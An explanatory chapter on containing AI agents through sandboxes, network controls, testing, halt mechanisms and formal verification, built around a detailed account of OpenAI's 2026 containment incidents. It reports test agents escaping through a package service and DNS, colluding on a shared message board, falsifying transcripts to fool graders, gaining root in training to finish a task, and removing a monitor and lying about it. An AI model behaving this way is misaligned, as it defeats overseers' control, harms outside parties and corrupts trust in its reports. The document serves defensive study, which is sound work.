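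New code has had less testing than old code. Anthropic concluded from its products that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable, but the proxy that Anthropic wrote failed. The patches that followed OpenAI's tests are a reason not to trust established software too much either. A sensible compromise is to use well-tested isolation software, remove every virtual device the task doesn't need, and keep custom code at the boundary short.

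Combining layers helps only if they fail separately. A single kernel flaw can defeat a container, a Landlock rule and a root daemon that all run on the same kernel. A virtual machine and a network filter on another computer don't share this weakness, so an agent that escaped from the virtual machine would still face the filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar combination of sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters.

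A same-kernel sandbox is often enough for a programmer who watches an agent work on a familiar project. The most likely problem is a mistaken command, and the sandbox adds only milliseconds. An agent that runs unattended and reads text from strangers should have a small virtual machine, with the supervisor and the network filter outside it, especially if the model is good at finding security flaws. gVisor is a reasonable substitute where small virtual machines aren't available and the agent's tools work with it. Confidential virtual machines are most useful when the owner doesn't trust the host, for example because another company runs it, but Airlock still needs processors that its developers couldn't buy.

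## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: which boundaries held

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment with no direct internet access and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report is useful evidence about privilege separation because the agents were good at finding security flaws and encountered several boundaries in turn.

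The incident involved two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. Both were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a given piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that the test would measure the models' full abilities.

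### The intended design

Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and whatever other tools the task needed. OpenAI set the network limits separately from the container. Some types of run had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache with its own rules.

Agents often need to install software packages, but OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package sites directly. It ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, inside the research network. Agents requested packages from this service, which used its internet access to fetch them.

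Artifactory resembles the filtering proxies in earlier examples, but those can be small programs. It is a large product with user accounts, file storage, plug-ins and an administrator's interface, so it gave the agents much more code to attack.

### Administrator rights didn't open the network

On 9 July, an agent gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Administrator rights inside the virtual machine gave the agent no power over controls outside it, as Guan and colleagues' rule about higher privilege domains predicts.

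The agent then got out through the package service by exploiting flaws that let it use the service's own internet connection, which made the service a confused deputy.

On 8 July, the day before any agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine, agents reached an outside website through the package service, without needing the virtual machine. They had access to that service because they were allowed to install packages, and it could open a route to the internet for them. Taking over the virtual machine did not open a direct route.

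The agents had not changed the network rules, so in this respect the containment property still held. The network controls did not meet Anderson's requirement that the check always run. They checked connections from the sandbox, but a request sent through the package service left the network with the service's rights.

An allowlist entry for a service therefore gives the agent whatever the service can do for it, including anything a flaw in the service makes possible. Before adding a service to the list, the owner should find out what it can connect to. The agents could not have used a package store to reach the internet if the store had no internet connection and a separate program filled it with approved packages. But an agent would have to wait whenever it needed a package that nobody had approved yet.

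The evidence that the outside controls worked is limited. OpenAI describes one refused attempt in detail, but the controls may still have had flaws that the agent had no reason to look for once it had found an easier route.

### A shared service connects its users

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but this boundary failed before the network boundary did. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in the package service. At first they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given many runs the same login, which let them post and read notes.

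On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn the shared login into administrator credentials. They could then change the service's settings and run their own commands inside it. Those settings belonged in the control set because they helped determine what the service would do for an agent.

OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents had created a new message board by 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that posting on it required only the permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory isn't designed to hide users' activity from one another. Separate logins would have made it easier to trace and cut off a single run, but keeping the agents apart would have required separate copies of the service or read-only access to a shared one.

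Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent six days at OpenAI and investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigation independently confirms that the package service connected agents that should have been isolated. It didn't set out to check OpenAI's report, and it excluded the earlier training incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

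METR and OpenAI give different accounts of the agents' records. Many agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places, because the agent had substituted a different command for the one it appeared to run. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly recorded what the agents requested and the sandbox then ran something else. To know what an agent did, an owner therefore needs a program outside the sandbox to record the commands that actually ran.

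### A browser with administrator rights

OpenAI's investigators also found a simpler failure of privilege separation in the research model's training. An agent had to publish a post with a particular last-updated time on a local social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and discovered that its browser was running as root. It used the browser's root privileges to make itself an administrator and then changed the time.

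Restricting the agent's own account couldn't have prevented this, because the agent controlled a browser that ran as root and could use it to change anything on the machine that root could. The fix is to run the browser, and every other tool the agent controls, with no more rights than the agent has.

In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The query interface connected the agent to a more protected environment that held the library. The agent found a flaw in the interface, gained access to the original library and copied it.

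Both agents received a reward for finishing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed their infrastructure more often as the run went on. A tool with too many rights is especially harmful during training because the model can learn to look for other tools like it.

### The signals that OpenAI missed

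OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was.
- **27 June.** A security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
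- **5 July.** Heavy agent activity had made the package service crash. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the flaw they knew about.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The repairs had closed particular routes, but the rebuilt service could still reach the internet and agents could still send it requests, the same arrangement that had made those routes valuable.

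OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

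Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July while investigating an alert about its own systems.

### From the package service to the research cluster

That alert concerned a separate attack, in which the agents went beyond using the package service's connection and took over the machines it ran on. By 13 July they were running their own code inside the service. On 19 July, they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape one of the service's containers and gain root access to the host machine. From there they spread to connected systems.

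On the same day, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, where anyone on the network could read it. The model used the key material to regain administrator access. OpenAI had not known to replace the stolen key, so agents in a later run could still use it.

The agents eventually became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's research virtual machines. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which pass outside connections to internal machines. These may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

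By this stage, the containment property had failed. On 9 July, an agent had bypassed network rules that it couldn't change. Ten days later, agents had rights to create new network paths and held credentials belonging to the monitoring system, so some of the control set was within their reach.

The weak point was again the package service's position. Its container shared a kernel with the host machine, which was connected to systems that could administer the cluster. The service needed neither the shared kernel nor that connection to supply packages. OpenAI had confined the service less strictly than the agents, even though it was exposed to everything they sent.

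One outside control, the monitoring tool, did work. It detected unusual use of the package service's identity, and its alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI says that customer data and products were unaffected.

### The redesign

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by requiring every workload in this research environment to run in a small virtual machine, initially denying all outgoing connections, and blocking the package service, which it later removed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

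The new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. Its main parts correspond closely to the weaknesses that the agents exploited:

| Weakness in July | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents broke out of their sandboxes | High-risk code runs in virtual-machine sandboxes that separate it from the host |
| One indirect route defeated the network limits | Two independent layers limit the network, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster |
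| The package service had more access than the agents and was easier to attack | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services |
| Agents with cluster rights created new network paths | Separate controls stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries |

The second network layer might not have stopped the July escape. If both layers had permitted the package service and the service had kept its internet access, the agents could have used the same route. The change to supporting services and a new rule that bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, are therefore at least as important as the second layer. The rule allows these workloads a cached internet service where a task needs one.

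The last change in the table protects the control set. An agent that takes over a service should not gain the right to rewrite the firewall around it. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are rights a program holds even when it is not using them, so an agent that compromises a service gains fewer rights.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an internal research model got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up the network addresses of websites. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model had to identify the author of a blog post and that its search tool had returned nothing useful. It then sent questions to a public chatbot. As in July, the way out was a supporting service that the sandbox needed for ordinary work and that could connect to systems outside it.

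Monitors detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI blocked the route in two independent layers and restricted the lookups to approved names and record types. It also paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. They found new paths to the internet, as well as the virtual-machine escapes and hidden communication already mentioned, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. By then the company had cut many of the environment's outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security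 risks*, the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access.

This result is uncomfortable for supervisor designers because owners rely partly on logging and authentication to keep control of an agent. A log stored on another machine is safer from tampering, but sending it there requires a connection that the agent may be able to misuse. Where possible, the connection should carry data in one direction and in a fixed format, and the receiving service should have no internet access.

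The tests also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression library. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Affected programs include Envoy, a network proxy. As with OpenSSH's zlib bug, reviewing those programs' own code would not have revealed the flaw.

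OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The models practise browsing in an offline copy of part of the web, made from saved pages. In November, OpenAI said the network layer of this design cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. Diario TI's account of the October announcement is more qualified, because running and monitoring the experiments still requires some outside connections. Removing live access is a more thorough fix than filtering the requests that agents send through a supporting service, because it removes the main reason for giving that service an internet connection. However, a saved copy can't reproduce everything a live website does.

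### Whether hardening is a losing battle

Cotra objects that hardening test environments is bound to fail as the only defense. Events after July lend this some support. OpenAI rebuilt the package service, and agents got out through it again within two days. OpenAI then removed the service and strengthened the network, and a model got out through DNS. A defender has to find every such route because agents need only one, and newer models are better at finding them.

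One reply is that no single layer of defence has to be perfect. OpenAI argues that agents have to defeat every one of several independent controls, including the ones that detect an attack. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says its test agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The September escape also lasted hours, whereas in July the agents had internet access for eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

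But the monitors are also software and can have flaws. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

The other response is to make agents less inclined to attack their environment. Much of the pressure in July came from tasks that may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken tasks, to ask for help or stop when they encounter one, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Even before this training, some agents refused to join the attack after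 reading the board.

OpenAI also found that attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. That reduction may not be enough by itself. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven, and a single agent that finds a way out can pass it on to the others.

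Cotra's objection is therefore persuasive against relying on hardening alone, and OpenAI accepts this in its plans. The boundary still matters, particularly during training, when a developer has to contain a model before anyone knows whether its alignment training has worked. OpenAI says this is why it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage.

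## Testing the separation and stopping the agent

A machine may not enforce a boundary that its settings specify. On 29 July 2026 Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, reported that a misconfiguration had let models reach the public internet during a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment before the test began would have exposed the mistake.

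### Checks from the agent's account

An operator should test the separation from a shell opened through the launcher that starts the agent, so that the shell has the same account, file view and system call filter as the agent. Logging in to the agent's account from an ordinary terminal would test only the account. If a test fails, a forbidden change has gone through, so the operator should use a spare machine with the same set-up or attempt only harmless changes, such as adding a blank line.

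The checks follow from the control set:

| Attempt | Who makes it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Change or replace the policy file | Agent's account | Refused, and the file is identical afterwards |
| Change the enforcement program or stop its process | Agent's account | Refused, and the program keeps running |
| Change the start-up or update settings | Agent's account | Refused |
| Alter or delete an existing log entry | Agent's account | Refused, and the entry is identical afterwards |
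| Read or replace an administrator credential | Agent's account | Refused |
| Open an outside connection without the proxy | Agent's account | No connection |
| Open a permitted connection through the proxy | Agent's account | Succeeds |
| Stop the supervisor while the agent is working | Administrator | The agent and all its subprocesses stop |
| Start the agent while the supervisor is off | Administrator | The agent doesn't start |
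| Order a halt | Administrator | All the agent's processes end within the promised time |

Most of these checks pass when an attempt fails, so a broken test can look like a good result. A mistyped path, for instance, also produces an error. The operator can rule this out by repeating the attempt from an administrator's account, where it should succeed.

The checks with the supervisor off are worth running even if the vendor promises its product fails closed. Some products keep running without protection, as Claude Code does by default when its Linux sandbox can't start.

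Nothing in the table would reveal a confused deputy such as the nightly backup task, because the agent's own account still can't write to the policy file. The operator also has to review the outside programs that read files the agent can write.

Ready-made tools can do part of this work. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* announces a program for testing the sandboxes of AI agents. A general tool can test common restrictions, but it doesn't account for the details of a particular setup, such as where the owner keeps the policy or which backup task runs at night.

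### Why a passed test goes out of date

An update to the agent program can change a default or make the program read settings from a new folder that the existing rules leave writable. A new tool may run with more rights than the agent has, like the browser that ran as root in OpenAI's training. Permitting another service also expands what the agent can reach, and a test of the network filter won't detect this because the filter is working as intended.

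A more capable model can invalidate an old test result even if nothing on the machine has changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new ones. The failures were partly due to persistence, since a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. A boundary that held because earlier models stopped after a few attempts may not hold against a model that tries for days.

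Most of the checks in the table take seconds, so a launcher could run them before every session and refuse to start the agent if one gives the wrong result. A search for unknown flaws takes far longer, so it is best done when the owner adopts a new model or permits a new service.

### Using models to test containment

OpenAI now runs such searches all the time. In August 2026, it said it was investing in automation to attack its boundaries continuously with its own models. By November, according to OpenAI, teams of its strongest models were trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

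The company has also tied these tests to its decisions about training. It said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that it had reserved substantial computing power for continuous tests and had made large-scale tests part of its safety cases. A safety case, which is also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments are not yet as rigorous for AI models as they are in those industries.

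When a test agent gets out, engineers learn of a flaw they can repair. The tests before October found several flaws that OpenAI's staff had not known about. Testing can also find flaws that few people would have put on a checklist. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, for example, reports that agents in separate virtual machines exchanged made-up secrets through the timing of a shared processor cache.

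A search that finds no flaws is much weaker evidence. It shows only that these models, with this much computing power and these goals, didn't succeed. A model in training may become better at finding flaws than the models that tested its sandbox. The testers may also not have tried hard. An operator can estimate how thorough they are by planting a few known flaws and counting how many the testers report, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

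The tests also have to cover supporting services, such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's agents found flaws in both.

### A scale for comparing sandboxes

Tests of one company's systems don't help a buyer who has to choose between products. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project from March 2026 that is still under community review, tries to make products comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

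| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | No limit on memory |
| 1 | Cooperative: the confined program can ignore the limit | Network settings that programs may or may not read |
| 2 | Enforced by software that the program can't bypass from inside, but that an operator can reconfigure | A filtering proxy |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel and irreversible once applied | Landlock rules or a seccomp filter |
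| 4 | Structural: the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox | A virtual machine without a network device |

A second number, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the owner can adjust each control. An on-off switch scores 1, and separate rules for each resource score 3.

The project has scored 26 products, including E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, and nono, a sandbox for the user's own computer. Their strength scores are almost opposites:

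| Layer | E2B | nono |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | None |
| Files | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 3 |
| Control of destructive actions | None | 3 |
| Logging | 1 | 3 |

If a missing control counts as zero, E2B averages 2.3 and nono 2.6. These averages make the products look similar, but a buyer who considered only separation from the host would choose E2B.

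Under the taxonomy, a tool addresses the threat of an agent sending private data to a stranger only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. nono passes, but E2B fails because it stores secrets as ordinary settings that the agent can read. E2B's virtual machine protects the host well, but the agent can leak a secret that is already inside without leaving the virtual machine. georgebuilds describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials as the most common set-up, and says it gives a false sense of security.

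The scores overrate nono if the owner's main fear is a kernel flaw. Its six 3s all depend on the same kernel, so one serious flaw could remove all six protections at once. E2B's virtual machine would probably still confine an agent that had taken over the kernel inside it.

The same problem affects the project's advice on combining products, which is to take the higher score in each layer. By that rule, adding nono to Claude Code gives a score of 3 in every layer except resource limits, but both products still rely on one kernel. Adding a tool called Warden to E2B raises the credentials score from 1 to 2, but security improves only if the owner also removes the readable secrets from the virtual machine.

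In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder welcomes the scale but notes that the project inferred nearly all its scores from documentation. The scale also has no layer for stopping an agent after containment fails, and its logging score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. No layer covers the control set itself, either. For example, a proxy scores 2 because an operator can reconfigure it, whether or not the agent can obtain the operator's password.

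Separate scores are still better than a single grade. In its sandboxing guidance, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also rates isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host machine and the network.

### Logs and stop controls

An agent that can edit its log can remove entries that would lead someone to stop it, so the log has to be on the supervisor's side of the boundary or further away, like Airlock's copy in an external ledger. Monitors need the same protection. The Vanguard USA cites a report that an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during internal coding work at OpenAI and then lied about it.

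Someone also has to act on what the log shows. OpenAI had several early signals before the Hugging Face break-in and accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

A stop button inside the agent program depends on the process it is supposed to stop. On a Linux machine, the supervisor can instead put the agent and everything it starts into one control group, a kernel feature for managing sets of processes, and end the group at once. If the agent is in a virtual machine, the host can switch the virtual machine off. Neither method ends a job that the agent has already handed to an outside scheduler or another server.

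The supervisor can also cut the agent's connection to its language model. The agent program may keep running, but it has no new instructions to carry out. OpenAI built a system on this principle for its research computers and announced it on 9 November 2026 under the name Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. A job that uses agents must have an approved safety case.
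2. The code sends this identifier with every request for model output. The requests go to an inference engine, the program that runs the model.
3. Before replying, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a halt, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine produces no more output for that job.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because research teams write the job code themselves and change it often. A stop control in the job code would be only as reliable as the least careful team. By contrast, the company has few versions of the engine code and manages them centrally. This placement also helps against a hostile agent, because taking over its sandbox, or even the job's code, wouldn't give it control of the engine.

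Control Room fails closed, so if the service breaks or somebody disables it, the engines refuse every request. An agent that crashed Control Room would stop itself along with everyone else's work. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI also searches continuously for engines running without the check.

Job identifiers are a possible weakness. A halt applies to one job, so an agent that could start a second job or use another job's identifier might keep running under a different one. Anything that issues or assigns identifiers therefore belongs in the control set.

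### What can happen in 35 seconds

OpenAI says a job's model output stops at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a halt order. The delay exists because engines cache recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room each time, which reduces traffic. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Suppose an agent needs five seconds for each step, where a step is one reply from the model and one command. It could take seven more steps after the order to stop, and a single step is enough to delete a folder or upload a stolen file. If the job ran 1,000 agents in parallel, they could take 7,000 steps in total.

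Most of those steps would probably continue what the agent was already doing, because the halt order goes to a service outside its sandbox and the agent has no obvious way to notice it. The delay therefore does the most harm when the order comes in the middle of an attack. An agent that did learn of the order could use the delay to leave a message for other agents or start a program that doesn't need the model.

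Such a program might outlast the halt. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running after Control Room marks the job as stopped. Control Room ends the model's output, but commands the agent has already started may continue. An operator should therefore freeze the sandbox and block its network connections when issuing the halt order, without waiting for the 35 seconds to pass. Afterwards, the operator should replace every credential the agent could have read. In July, one of OpenAI's models regained administrator access with a key that earlier agents had left behind.

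Deciding to halt a run can take much longer than 35 seconds. After the September alert about a model that had reached an outside chatbot, a person began a review within three minutes. The run continued for two and a half hours, partly because of confusion about whether to stop it, Diario TI reports. If Control Room had existed and staff had taken just as long to decide, its 35 seconds would have been less than half a percent of the delay.

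The rules OpenAI published in August also allow a long wait. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the job. An agent could therefore have about an hour after detection before anyone orders a pause. Control Room should shorten this, because a monitor can trigger the order automatically if the problem is serious enough. OpenAI hasn't published the time from detection to order.

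Automatic halts will sometimes stop harmless work, and the monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it added about 20% to the computing cost of the model output being monitored. But a group of agents acts too fast for a person to be the first line of defence. Coder's chief executive makes a similar argument from nuclear power, where automatic controls at the reactor act first and on-site operators second.

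Every software stop control also relies on the hardware beneath it. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for stop controls in hardware in a September 2025 speech. Ho argued that software protections assume that the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug.

### What a proof adds to testing

Tests cover a limited number of cases, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all of them. The best-known formally verified kernel is seL4, whose developers completed their first proof in 2009. A proof that the code matches its specification rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. seL4 has machine-checked proofs of varying depth for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors. On some processors, the proofs extend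 to the binary code that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

Later proofs showed that the specification enforces security properties. The important one for containing an agent is integrity, which means that no program can write to anything without the authority to do so. If the owner gives the agent no authority over the policy file, the proof guarantees that no sequence of system calls will let the agent write to it directly. Running tests on Linux, even millions of them, could not establish the same guarantee.

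The guarantee depends on assumptions, which the developers list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct | An error as programs enter or leave the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | The kernel begins in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
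| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The kernel uses out-of-date information about memory |
| Devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave properly | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (for secrecy only) | Programs pass secrets through timing |

The argument also relies on the developers' judgement. They worked out by hand which conditions make memory behave normally while the kernel itself is running, and the proof checker can't confirm that they found them all.

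The proof of secrecy covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a verified kernel could still allow the kind of hidden communication that OpenAI's test agents found through a processor cache. Testing is better suited to finding such channels because it uses the real hardware, which behaves in ways that the proof's model leaves out.

The owner is still responsible for configuring the system correctly, because the security proofs for seL4 assume a correct configuration. If the owner mistakenly gives the agent authority over the policy file, the kernel will let the agent change it. The proofs also don't cover what other programs, such as the backup task, do with their own authority.

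Agents need ordinary tools, so an owner would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and keep the supervisor outside that machine. The supervisor, its network proxy and the code for the virtual devices would still be unverified, and would process whatever the agent sent them. The owner would still have to run every check from the agent's account.
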